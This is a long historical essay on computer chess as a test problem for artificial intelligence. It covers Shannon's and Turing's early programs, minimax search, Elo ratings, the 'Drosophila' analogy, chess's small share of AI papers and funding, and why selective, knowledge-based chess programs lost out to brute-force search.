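# Did decades of work on computer chess help or distort artificial intelligence research?

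## How does a computer play chess, and why did AI's founders choose the game?

Computer chess, the study of programs that play chess, began in the late 1940s, before any machine could run such a program. For about half a century afterwards, chess was the best-known test problem in artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make computers do what takes intelligence in people. Several of AI's founders expected that a program able to beat the world champion would reveal how thinking works. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games, relying mainly on fast search that examined about 200 million positions a second. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the decades of work on chess helped AI or misdirected it.

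### From the game tree to a move

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules on draws bring every game to an end. In principle, one could therefore map every possible continuation from any position as a game tree, which branches for each legal move, each reply to that move, and so on until every branch ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Programmers measure the tree's depth in plies. A ply is one move by one player, so White's move and Black's reply make two plies.

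Anyone who had the complete tree of possible games could play perfectly by starting from the finished games and working backwards. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), the first published article on the subject, explains that every position is therefore already a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, imagined two players of unlimited intellect who draw for colours, look over the pieces, and then end the game by resignation or an agreed draw without making a move.

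The complete tree is too large to build. The historian Nathan Ensmenger works with averages of 38 legal moves a turn and 84 plies a game, which give 38^84, or about 5 × 10^132, possible lines of play (Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, prints the somewhat larger 10^134). He imagines that every atom in the universe, 10^75 by his count, is a computer that has examined a million positions a second since the Big Bang. Together they would have covered about 10^99 positions, a tiny fraction of the total. Shannon used rounder figures, about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves and forty pairs in a game, and arrived at 10^120 lines. At one line every microsecond, a machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

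A program therefore has to stop early and estimate. It follows the tree for a few plies and then applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores how good a position is for one side. Chess players had used a crude one for generations, in which a pawn counts 1, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Shannon turned this and a few other maxims into a formula. For each feature in the table below, the formula subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by the weight. The score is the sum of the results, and a positive score favours White.

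| Feature counted for each side | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are hard to defend, so they count against their owner. The king's value of 200 is too large for anything else to outweigh. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, one more doubled pawn than Black, and four more legal moves, the formula gives 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = +1.9, an advantage of roughly two pawns. Shannon offered the smaller weights as rough guesses and thought any chess principle had counterexamples.

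The evaluation function scores positions, and the program usually chooses a move from those scores by minimax, which assumes that each side always picks what is best for itself. Suppose a program searches two plies, with three possible moves for White and three replies to each for Black. High scores are good for White, so Black will pick the reply with the lowest score.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three possible replies | Score after Black's best reply |
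|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +9 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

White plays A. Move B could lead to the highest score in the table, +9, but only if Black blunders. B might win a queen if Black overlooks the threat, but lose heavily if Black sees it. Shannon illustrated the rule with an example that had the same structure, in which the three moves also came out at +1, −7 and −6. The other six scores here are invented.

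Deeper searches repeat the same step. With four plies, the program works back from the final positions to the current one, taking the minimum over Black's last moves, the maximum over White's moves before them, then a minimum and a maximum again. As Ensmenger points out, only the evaluation function requires any real knowledge of chess. A later shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, gets the same answer while skipping branches that cannot change it.

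Stopping the search at a fixed depth causes errors of its own. If the last ply is White's queen taking Black's queen, the formula shows White nine points ahead, even though Black is about to recapture. Programmers use the term "horizon effect" for the general problem that the evaluation leaves out anything past the depth limit, however disastrous. Shannon proposed applying the formula only to quiescent positions, in which no exchange of pieces is under way.

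### Putting a number on playing strength

Chess players also had a way to measure how strong a player was, and it worked just as well for a program. By the 1960s the US Chess Federation had adopted the rating system of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born physicist. An Elo rating is a number computed from game results. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes the scale as arbitrary, and only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. That difference gives an expected score, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a close approximation, where D is the stronger player's lead in points:

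expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.76, and a player rated 400 points above has 0.91. A draw counts as half a point, so an expected score of 0.76 doesn't necessarily mean a 76 percent chance of winning. Sixty wins, thirty-two draws and eight losses in a hundred games would also average 0.76.

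According to ChessBase's *The Elo rating system*, a player's rating then changes by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a constant called K. With K at 10, a player who draws against someone rated 200 points lower loses 2.6 points, while a win would gain 2.4. A program that enters human tournaments therefore gets a rating on the same scale as its opponents, and its makers can track that rating from year to year.

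### Shannon's two kinds of program

Shannon first presented his ideas at an engineering convention in New York in March 1949. A year later he published the technical paper and a version for general readers, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (Shannon, 1950). Much of the technical paper describes how to write the program. The program stores the board as 64 numbers, one for each square, with positive numbers for White's pieces, negative for Black's and zero for an empty square. One subprogram makes a move, six list the moves of the different pieces, one assembles all the legal moves and one evaluates positions. A master program does the minimaxing. Without evaluation and minimaxing, the machine could still play legal chess by choosing moves at random. Shannon tried a few games against that strategy and usually gave checkmate in four or five moves.

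Shannon then distinguished two ways of searching. A Type A program examines every variation to a fixed depth. This is called brute-force search, a term that also covers later programs that skip irrelevant branches through alpha-beta pruning. Shannon expected a Type A machine to be "both slow and a weak player". Looking ahead only three moves by each side, or six plies, with about thirty choices a turn, would produce around a billion positions. Even at a microsecond per position, which he considered very optimistic, one move would take more than sixteen minutes, and the machine's half of a forty-move game would take ten hours.

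Strong human players examine far fewer positions. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, had shown positions to masters and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. In the example Shannon reproduced, the master considered 44 positions along 16 lines, the longest nine plies deep.

A Type B program tries to get some of that economy through selective search. It keeps minimax and the evaluation function but changes which branches the machine follows. Shannon proposed two additions. The first was a test of whether a position had settled down. The program would keep searching while, for example, a piece was under attack from a less valuable one, but it would always look at least two moves ahead and never more than perhaps ten. The second was a score for each candidate move that decided whether to explore it at all. Checks, captures and attacks would score high, and the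 score required would rise with depth to narrow the search. Shannon saw that a careless filter would throw away moves that leave a piece open to capture, which look terrible at first sight but are frequently very strong.

Shannon clearly preferred Type B, but it is less clear how far he wanted machines to copy people. Ensmenger reads him as favouring an imitation of human thought, and the paper's closing pages offer support for this. They sketch a still more ambitious program that would recognise standard situations, such as a pinned piece or a rook tied to the defence of its back rank, and use them to suggest moves, much as a master does. Later researchers would call this a knowledge-based program, one that relies on encoded human concepts and plans more than on the number of positions it examines. Yet Shannon added at once that he was not proposing to design the strategy "in our own image".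 Because computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognition, he thought they should calculate more than people do, with some selection to limit the number of positions. He favoured Type B basically because it was more efficient on the machines of 1950, a reason that could weaken as machines got faster, unlike a belief that chess programs ought to think like people.

### Turing's paper machine

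In Britain, the mathematician Alan Turing had already played a game using a chess program. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) reports that he and his friend David Champernowne wrote a full set of playing rules in 1948; the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists* dates the program to 1947. No computer could run it, so Turing carried out the instructions himself with pencil and paper, taking more than half an hour a move. His piece values were close to Shannon's, with 3½ for a bishop and 10 for a queen. He added the square root of the number of moves each piece could make, along with small bonuses for castling, defended pieces and advanced pawns. The program had to follow captures until no more were possible. It beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner. In 1952 it lost to Turing's colleague Alick Glennie after 29 moves, when it took a pawn and lost its queen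 as a result.

In 2004 programmers at ChessBase, a chess software company, turned Turing's rules into a working program, but its moves differed from those in the recorded game in ten places, starting with the first move. Turing had advanced his king's pawn two squares, while the program wanted to advance it one. The rules award a pawn 0.2 for each rank it advances. For an exposed king, they deduct the square root of the number of squares a queen could reach from the king's position. Moving the pawn one square gains 0.2 and loses 1.0, while moving it two gains 0.4 and loses 1.4, so the one-square move scores 0.2 higher. The ChessBase programmer, Mathias Feist, concluded that Turing never calculated the score for that move because, as a chess player, he knew it was pointless. Friedel and Kasparov also report that Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, said to look for the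 bug in Turing and not in the program. Even when acting as a computer, Turing was searching selectively without noticing it, using judgement that was not in his written rules.

### The reasons the founders gave

Shannon thought chess was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he wanted to use it as a way into other problems where a machine works with more than numbers and must find a good answer without a fixed recipe. His list included designing electrical filters and relay circuits, routing telephone calls, translating languages, making military decisions, orchestrating a melody and carrying out logical deductions. He argued for starting with chess for four reasons. Its rules and goal are sharply defined. It is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. And people generally agree that playing it well takes thinking, so a successful machine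 would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by "thinking". In the popular article, Shannon added that a game against a human opponent gives a clear measure of what the machine can do.

The reason about thinking leaves open what people would conclude once the machine succeeded. A reader in 1950 could have accepted all of it and still expected a champion program to teach nothing about the mind.

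Turing wrote a pencil-and-paper chess program, but he did not think researchers should start with chess alone. At the end of his essay on whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, Turing (1950) asked which intellectual fields machines should try first. He wrote that many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another approach was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right, but thought researchers should try both.

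Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, expected much more from the game. He worked on chess programs with Allen Newell and Clifford Shaw in the 1950s, and in 1958 he was among those who forecast a computer champion within ten years. Ensmenger quotes his view that chess is "the intellectual game par excellence" and that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But for Newell and Simon, a program had to make good moves for the right reasons, and they valued the work as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought.

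The founders had at least two different goals for computer chess. Shannon's would be met if chess produced techniques that worked on other problems, whether or not they resembled human thinking. Simon's required a program that played somewhat as people do, so a machine that won by other means would not meet it. People who disagree about whether chess helped AI are often judging it against different goals.

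### The reasons they did not give

Ensmenger doubts that the formal merits of chess explain why AI researchers favored it. Checkers, Nim and Go also have clear rules and clear winners, and early researchers tried all three. Ensmenger argues that chess stood out because of the culture around it. Europeans had for centuries regarded the game as one of the highest uses of the intellect, and chess-playing machines had fascinated them since 1770, when Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited the Mechanical Turk, a supposed automaton with a human player hidden inside. Go had no comparable status outside Asia.

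Chess also had practical advantages for researchers. Players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, so programmers had a huge stock of past games, opening manuals and endgame puzzles in nearly machine-readable form. Textbooks already assigned numerical values to the pieces. Correspondence players were used to playing opponents they never saw. Tournaments supplied rules, publicity and ratings, and a programmer could show a sponsor that a program had improved since the previous year, which was much harder for people working on language or reasoning.

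Many programmers also liked the game, so people who wanted to write chess programs already had access to computers. Turing and Shannon both played, and IBM's early programming staff included a US Open champion. A 1965 article on hiring programmers advised employers to look for chess players.

Ensmenger's account is persuasive about why chess kept its place but weaker on why the founders picked it. The Elo system arrived more than a decade after Shannon's paper and cannot have influenced him. Shannon's requirement that the problem be neither trivial nor too hard also explains more of the choice than Ensmenger allows. It rules out Nim, which can be played perfectly with a short calculation in binary numbers, and it counts against Go, which has so many legal moves that searching the whole board becomes impractical after a few plies. Checkers passes most of Shannon's tests, so the prestige of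 chess probably did decide the choice between those two games.

### The fruit fly

By the 1970s researchers routinely called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work, and the comparison means that chess could give AI a similarly cheap and simple experimental subject. The phrase comes from Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, who had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, led a group at Stanford that played a year-long match by telegraph against the Moscow institute. Recalling the conversation more than twenty years later in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989), he placed the remark "probably in 1966", during the match, and supposed that Kronrod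 was answering physicists who wanted their machine back. Ensmenger traces the comparison's first appearance in print to a 1973 article by Simon.

McCarthy defended the choice of chess by imagining a critic of Thomas Hunt Morgan, who began working with fruit flies around 1910. The critic asks why Morgan doesn't study the genetics of elephants, which are far more useful than flies. Morgan could have replied that flies produce a new generation in two weeks, that thousands fit in a bottle and that they cost little to feed. Geneticists wanted to learn how inheritance works, not to breed better flies, and flies let them learn it quickly. Morgan's students Calvin Bridges and Alfred Sturtevant used flies to draw the first maps of where genes lie on chromosomes.

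The fly also changed the science that used it. Drawing on the historian Robert Kohler, Ensmenger describes how geneticists bred a variable wild insect into a standard laboratory animal suited to mapping chromosomes. The study of how traits pass from parent to offspring flourished because the fly suited that work. Other organisms, such as the bread mould *Neurospora*, received little attention for a time, and embryology, the study of how an egg becomes an animal, was neglected.

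## How much of AI research was about chess?

Chess could have held AI back, as the fruit fly held back embryology, only if it took up a large share of the field's money, people or attention. Ensmenger believes it did. He writes that "chess dominates AI" much as the fly dominates the history of genetics, and that deep minimax search overshadowed other problems and techniques in the mid-twentieth century.

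His figures are hundreds of academic papers on computer chess, thousands of working programs and millions of games. Without a total for AI as a whole, they don't show that chess dominated the field. "Dominate" could also mean at least three things: that chess was famous with the public, that it was a favourite example in AI writing, or that it took up a large share of the field's papers, staff and money. The first two are certainly true, but chess's share of the work looks small wherever anyone can count it.

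### Fame

By the mid-1960s people were already using chess as a proxy for AI in public arguments. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Dreyfus, who had never claimed to be a skilled player, lost badly, and a bulletin for AI researchers ran a headline celebrating his defeat. As Ensmenger points out, the result had no bearing on Dreyfus's wider critique. The game worked as a reply only because people saw chess as a sign of AI's general progress.

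Matches between American and Soviet programs kept computer chess in the news through the 1970s. Its fame peaked in May 1997, when *Newsweek* put Deep Blue's match against Kasparov on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". A later book jacket mentioned Deep Blue's win alongside Orville Wright's first flight and the moon landing. The excitement soon faded, and commentators began asking what the win had shown.

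### An example to write about

Chess has been a standard example in AI since Shannon and Turing, and few other problems attracted so many of the field's founders. In 1991 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), the field's main international meeting, held a panel on the game's future in AI. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), which summarizes the panel, lists McCarthy, Newell, Shannon, Simon and Turing among those who had put significant effort into computer chess.

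Around 1990 some people in computer chess were looking for a replacement for chess. In the preface to a collection of essays on the field, Thompson (1990), who had built the chess machine Belle with Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, mentioned the hope that Go would become the *Drosophila* of AI "where chess has failed".

Chess still stayed in the textbooks. Ensmenger supports his claim that chess was important to AI by citing its appearance on the jackets of major AI books and how rarely discussions of AI omit it. But the works he cites for this were published between 1998 and 2010, after Deep Blue's victory, so they are much better evidence of the reputation chess had by then than of what laboratories were doing in 1975.

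### The share of papers

Nobody seems to have published a count of chess papers in AI by decade, but a rough count is possible for the early years of IJCAI, which first met in 1969 and then every two years. The table below classifies the titles listed in IJCAI (1969), IJCAI (1971), IJCAI (1973), IJCAI (1975) and IJCAI (1977). The totals include some panels and invited talks.

| Year | Entries | On chess | On other games, or on game playing in general |
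|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| 1971 | 66 | 0 | 1 |
| 1973 | 85 | 1 | 2 |
| 1975 | 148 | 1 | 1 |
| 1977 | 235 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 597 | 3 | 6 |

Three titles out of 597 is half of one percent. Hans Berliner, a chess master turned computer scientist, wrote one of the three and co-wrote another.

A paper can deal with chess without mentioning it in the title. In 1975 three Soviet researchers presented a paper on reducing search in "an important class of exhaustive problems". They belonged to the group behind Kaissa, which had won the first world computer chess championship the year before, so chess was probably one of those problems. Adding that paper and a 1977 panel on game playing brings the total to five, which is still under one percent. Even if the true total were five times as high, chess would account for only about 4 percent of the entries.

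The 1977 conference also gives a good picture of what other AI researchers were doing. IJCAI's *Proceedings of the Fifth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (I)* (1977) and its second volume sort the ordinary papers into 51 sessions. Natural language had ten sessions, computer vision nine, knowledge representation six, and robotics and theorem proving three each, while chess shared one with backgammon. There were also programs that advised doctors on antibiotics, glaucoma and doses of digitalis, a heart drug.

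Most of this work couldn't have used minimax, because a program that reads newspaper stories or finds ribs in a chest X-ray has no opponent to plan against. Search in a broader sense was common in AI, but Ensmenger makes a much stronger claim than that.

Game playing got more attention than its share of papers would suggest. One of about a dozen invited panels in 1977 was about it, and the speakers included the programmers who wrote MacHack and Chess 4.6, the strongest chess program of the day.

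The journal *Artificial Intelligence* would be the other obvious place to count chess papers. *Artificial intelligence in perspective* (Bobrow, 1993) reports that its first fifty volumes, from 1970 to 1991, held almost six hundred papers, but there is no matching count of chess papers from which to calculate their share.

### Money and people

The evidence on money is patchier. One useful document is a grant request from Stanford, where McCarthy's colleagues included Arthur Samuel, the author of a famous checkers program. If chess was going to take over a budget anywhere, a laboratory run by these two would be a likely place. In June 1969 McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1969), in *The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, asked ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for $1,975,859 to cover eighteen months, or about $1.3 million a year. The request also covered DENDRAL, a project on working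 out the structure of organic molecules. Its abstract lists six main research areas:

- representation theory
- the mathematical theory of computation
- machine interaction with the physical world
- speech recognition
- heuristic search
- models of cognitive processes

Heuristic search could have included some work on games, but the abstract doesn't mention chess.

ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972, spent heavily on speech understanding in the first half of the 1970s. By late 1975 it had moved computer vision and automatic programming into larger programmes on image understanding and software technology. In the 1980s its Strategic Computing Initiative paid for work towards a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. Companies meanwhile invested in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to jobs such as diagnosing faults.

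Chess was awkward for a public agency to support. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) describes persuading a DARPA programme manager that a graduate student's thesis, which used tactical chess positions to study pattern matching, was scientifically worthwhile. The manager agreed to support it but asked the student not to acknowledge the agency when he published. McCarthy thought the manager might have been right. New DARPA directors were always looking for projects to cancel, and Senator William Proxmire's staff were looking for candidates for his Golden Fleece award, which ridiculed public spending he considered wasteful.

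The story is a single undated recollection. It shows that chess was a liability in Washington and that some chess research received funding its acknowledgements didn't mention. A count of grants with "chess" in the title would miss this money. McCarthy adds that many other theses used chess. He suspected that Hitech and Deep Thought, the two leading American chess machines of the late 1980s, had escaped attack partly because special-purpose hardware was in fashion.

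David Wilkins of SRI International, a research institute in California, complained in general terms at the 1991 panel about the "lack of funding for chess", and said it was significant that the game had produced so many results despite it. He gave no figures. He was also arguing that chess had been good for AI, and a small budget makes the results look better.

The teams seem to have been small. The collection that Thompson introduced has chapters on three of the strongest programs of the time, with four authors for Deep Thought, three for Cray Blitz and two for Hitech. Author lists can leave people out, but nine people is few for the top of a field. The prize money was also modest. The three Fredkin prizes, the best-known awards in computer chess, totaled $115,000, about 6 percent of what Stanford had requested in 1969.

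IBM is the big exception, although only at the end. According to McCarthy, the company was a pioneer of AI between 1956 and 1959. Its researchers wrote the first chess program to use the full board, a program that proved theorems in plane geometry and a language for processing lists, and they experimented with machine learning. IBM then abandoned AI as a whole, including chess, in what he calls a purge, and IBM Research did nothing it called AI until 1983. He attributes this to an internal power struggle, one or two hostile philosophers and an executive who worried that the public would find AI threatening, though he concedes that a historian could probably correct some of this.

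By 1990 IBM employed three of the four people who wrote the Deep Thought chapter, and it went on to build Deep Blue. Ensmenger puts the cost at "millions of dollars", without a breakdown. That was a lot for one chess machine, and IBM could have spent it on other research. But it was company money, spent mainly in the 1990s, so it can't have been taken from the language or vision projects of earlier decades. The spending also fits McCarthy's 1989 remark that sponsors stop objecting to frivolity once publicity is the point.

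### A field of its own

As AI grew, chess programmers set up their own institutions. They had held an annual tournament in North America since 1970. In 1977, the year IJCAI had only one chess paper, they founded the International Computer Chess Association, which later published a quarterly journal.

At the 1991 panel, Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote a chess program at the University of Alberta, distinguished research that uses chess to test ideas about intelligence from research on making chess programs stronger. He said the first kind had turned into the second, and a new field of "computer chess" had grown up that was generally of little interest to AI researchers. He thought the field's credibility problem was well deserved.

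McCarthy said that so little of this work reached AI's journals because most of the effort went into chess as a sport or a commercial product, neither of which has scientific papers as its main output. Both also reward people for keeping improvements secret. Peter Jennings's Microchess, written in 1976 for an early microprocessor, was the first software package for microcomputers to sell more than 50,000 copies, and amateurs and companies wrote hundreds of other chess programs over the next few decades. Counting papers therefore understates how much work went into chess. But much of the uncounted work came from hobbyists and businesses, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have worked on other AI problems.

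Two articles in the association's journal describe how chess lost standing among AI researchers. Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) wrote that it had gone from a prominent application of AI to a peripheral area, though they saw signs of a recovery. Frey (1991), a researcher at Northwestern University, reported that most of the AI community now regarded computer chess as a "misguided child", a view he thought was wrong.

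These witnesses all cared about chess, so they may have been inclined to think others undervalued it, but what they say about the late 1980s agrees with the small numbers from the 1970s. But Frey also wrote that chess had been central to AI "some years ago", and Donskoy and Schaeffer thought much the same. If "central" means a large share of the papers, that can't have been true at IJCAI between 1969 and 1977. It is more believable of the 1950s, when AI consisted of a few small groups and Newell, Simon and Shaw were writing a chess program while IBM's researchers wrote another, though nobody has counted the papers from those years either. Frey may also have meant only that chess was the example everyone knew.

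The rest of AI did not rush to adopt the chess programmers' methods either. Tony Marsland, another Alberta researcher, wrote the short history that opens the collection Thompson prefaced. He thought tournament results had given good evidence by 1980 that deeper search could more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge, but that AI researchers had been slow to accept the idea. Brute force had taken over computer chess by then, while most AI researchers were still trying to put more knowledge into their programs.

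## Why did programs that imitated human players lose?

From the 1950s into the 1990s, researchers kept trying to build programs that chose moves somewhat as people do, using chess knowledge to narrow the search. Some programs used this knowledge only to discard unpromising moves before an ordinary search. Others used it to form plans, and searched just enough to check them.

### Knowledge as a filter

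The program that Newell, Shaw and Simon finished in 1958 was meant to make good moves for good reasons. Its knowledge was a set of goals, such as keeping material level, controlling the centre and developing the pieces. Each goal had one routine that proposed moves and another that judged whether a position served the goal. The program compared the results goal by goal, in order of importance, instead of adding them into a single score, and played the first move that was good enough. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes the design as a mixture of search and rules of thumb that reduced the number of moves to explore. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the program took more than an hour to make a move.

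A much simpler design already existed. *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1988, a reprint of their 1958 article) describes a program that looked two moves ahead for each side, added up material and mobility, and chose its move by minimax.

At about the same time, Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM wrote a program that chose moves by working through a fixed list of questions, such as whether the king was in check, whether either side could win material and whether castling was possible. It considered at most seven moves per turn and looked four plies ahead, so it evaluated no more than 7^4, or 2,401, final positions. A full search, with about 35 legal moves per turn, would have reached 1.5 million. The program was still not a good player. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, wrote that the programs of the late 1950s could only hope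 to beat beginners.

Richard Greenblatt's MacHack, the MIT program that beat Dreyfus, was much stronger. It used about fifty rules to score each legal move for plausibility, then searched only the moves with the highest scores. In tournaments it kept 15 moves at each of the first two plies, 9 at each of the next two and 7 at the fifth, which gives at most 127,575 final positions instead of more than 52 million. Berliner reports that it soon reached a Class C rating, just below the median for human tournament players. But *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) points out that MacHack also had a better evaluation function than earlier programs and a table of positions it had already examined. The plausibility filter therefore doesn't explain all of its strength.

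### Rules from the chess books

Barbara Huberman, a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, tried to program what chess books teach about endings. *A Program to Play Chess End Games* (Huberman, 1968) covers three endings in which Black has only a king. White has a rook in one, two bishops in another, and a bishop and a knight in the third, which is by far the hardest.

She replaced the usual evaluation function with two tests, *better* and *worse*, that compare a new position with the one White started from. *Worse* picks out disasters such as stalemate, and *better* picks out progress. The program rejects any move that leads to a worse position and plays the first one that leads to a better position. If no single move does, it searches until it can force a better position against every reply. It then plays the moves that lead there and repeats the process from the new position.

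The tests came from the books. In one manual, for example, the former world champion José Raúl Capablanca says White should use the rook to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Huberman showed how to turn this advice into a yes-or-no function, so that a position with the king confined to the edge counts as better than one where it is still free.

The program won all three endings, and Huberman gave an informal proof that it would reach checkmate from any winning position. It sometimes passed over an obviously stronger move because it stopped at the first improvement. She found it "surprisingly difficult" to translate the books for the program. They gave advice and sample games but left more for readers to work out than she had expected, including which features of a position mattered. Each ending also needed its own definitions of better and worse positions.

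Huberman tried to have the machine do some of this work. In the rook ending, she had it record which patterns had led to success in its own searches. Of more than fifty positions that would normally have needed a search, it moved without one in 16, including seven of the last ten. This was promising, but the whole method depended on Black having few replies. If Black had a rook or a queen, the search would become too large without further changes.

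McCarthy still admired the idea in 1989. He said that chess players compare related positions, while programs score each one almost from scratch. But he conceded that Huberman's version would not extend to the full game.

### Berliner's tactics analyser

Berliner's thesis dealt with the middle game. Programs had barely improved between 1968 and 1973, and he took this as a sign that their basic design was near its limits. The best of them searched about five plies. He had watched programs give up material for five or six moves in a row to postpone a loss they could not avoid. This was a severe form of what he named the horizon effect.

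Masters could look much further ahead than these programs. Berliner printed a position in which a former world champion, playing twenty games at once, sacrificed his queen and forced mate nine moves later, 19 plies in all. Berliner believed that 99 percent of masters would find the combination. A program that examined ten moves in each position could not search to the end of it.

His own program, CAPS-II, dealt only with tactics, the forcing sequences that win or lose material. It described a position by the relations between pieces and squares, such as which piece had to stay put to guard another. These descriptions suggested moves, and the search only had to verify them. When a line went badly, a component called the Causality Facility looked for the cause and suggested moves that might prevent the damage. If a bishop captured a rook in that line, for example, the program could consider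 moving the rook, guarding it or blocking the bishop's path, and ignore almost everything else.

CAPS-II followed only 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average, and it regularly searched ten plies deep. It solved some long problems that other programs could not, but it missed problems that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved. Over a whole game it played worse than the leading programs. Berliner wrote that a chess program, "like a chain, hangs by its weakest link", and CAPS-II still lacked some tactical ideas and had almost no positional knowledge.

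He expected more programming to repair these weaknesses. But by 1986 he was competing with Hitech, a machine that used custom chips to generate moves quickly.

### Plans and patterns

Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer and world champion for most of the period from 1948 to 1963, tried to program his own way of thinking, which he described in *Computers, Chess, and Long-Range Planning* (1970). His program, Pioneer, was meant to pick a target, trace the paths by which a piece could reach it, and then consider only the other pieces that could help or interfere in time. It solved a few composed endgame studies but never played in a tournament, so it has no rating to compare with MacHack's.

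PARADISE, which David Wilkins wrote at Stanford in the late 1970s, made more use of plans. It had about 200 rules that recognised patterns in sharp middle-game positions and suggested plans, such as luring away the piece that guards a mating square. A plan could guide the search for several plies before the program had to analyse a position afresh. Its search trees contained tens or hundreds of positions, about as many as a master considers, and it found combinations as long as 19 plies. But it worked only where there was a tactical win to find, and it could not play a whole game.

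Robert Levinson's Morph did play whole games, and it had to learn its own chess knowledge. Levinson did not program in the values of the pieces, or even that it was good to have them. Morph looked only one ply ahead. It scored the position after each legal move by the patterns in that position, then chose the move that left the opponent worst off. A pattern could be a network of attacks and defences or a material balance, such as two pawns up and a rook down. Each had a weight between 0 and 1. After every game, the program created, generalised or deleted patterns and adjusted the weights according to the result.

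Levinson and colleagues reported "many encouraging signs" after three months but gave no rating. Morph never became a strong player.

### What kept going wrong

A filter can ruin a good analysis with one mistake. Suppose it keeps the right move 95 percent of the time. Over five plies, the chance that it keeps every move that matters is 0.95^5, or 77 percent. Over ten plies it is 60 percent. The 95 percent is invented and real errors are not independent, but the example shows that filtering moves to search deeper also gives the filter more chances to go wrong.

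When a program discards moves, its worst errors come early in the tree, as David Slate and Larry Atkin warned. Their own Northwestern University program gave up selective search for brute force. Sacrifices are especially likely to be wrongly discarded, as Shannon had foreseen. Marsland thought that discarding moves was generally unreliable and best avoided. He gives the example of Blitz, which began as a selective program. The time saved by filtering moves was often not worth the risk, and its programmers dropped the filter once they had a faster computer. As Cray Blitz, the program won the world computer championship in 1983.

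Knowledge also took time to apply. When alpha-beta works well, each extra ply multiplies a chess program's work by about six. A program that spends six times as long on every position therefore searches about one ply less, so its knowledge has to improve its play more than that ply would. Schaeffer told the 1991 panel that no competitive program used AI languages or AI methods of representing knowledge, because they were too slow. Levinson explained the poor results of the AI approaches in much the same way.

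Kaissa's programmers ran into the same trade-off. Minor moves often make no difference to a capture elsewhere on the board, so they tried to make the program analyse the capture once and reuse the result. But as Marsland explains, working out whether a move affected the capture could take as long as analysing the capture again.

The rules also had gaps, and asking better players for more rules didn't always help. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Thought, told the panel that capable chess experts had revised its evaluation function several times without significantly improving the machine, and had occasionally made it worse. He suggested that experts should only name the features that mattered, such as isolated pawns, and leave most of the weighting to statistics from recorded games.

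Programmers also had trouble finding out why a program had made a bad move. The cause could be a missing rule, a clash between two rules or a search that stopped too soon. Schaeffer complained that after more than thirty years nobody understood how search and knowledge interacted or what errors they introduced, and that nobody was developing tools for defining chess knowledge.

A faster computer let a brute-force program search one ply deeper, which corrected some mistakes of many kinds without anyone having to diagnose them. The program still made plenty of mistakes, and Berliner was right that searching deeper only moved the horizon. But with a knowledge-based program, the programmer had to find each fault, write a rule for it and hope that the new rule didn't interfere with the old ones.

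The contest was hardly fair, though, because Huberman, Berliner and Wilkins were writing theses and were at least as interested in representing knowledge as in winning games. Their programs did not get the years of tournament testing that the best search programs had. Selective programs that competed for longer sometimes did well. One of them, Chaos, tied with Belle for first place at the 1980 world computer championship.

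Belle beat Chaos convincingly in the playoff, and Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence up to then that search depth mattered more than chess knowledge. But a playoff between two programs, one of them with special hardware, is weak evidence for such a general claim. The fact that Chaos was by then one of the few selective programs left is stronger evidence, because programmers who wanted to win had good reason to keep a method that worked.

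### A pawn ending that seemed to need a plan

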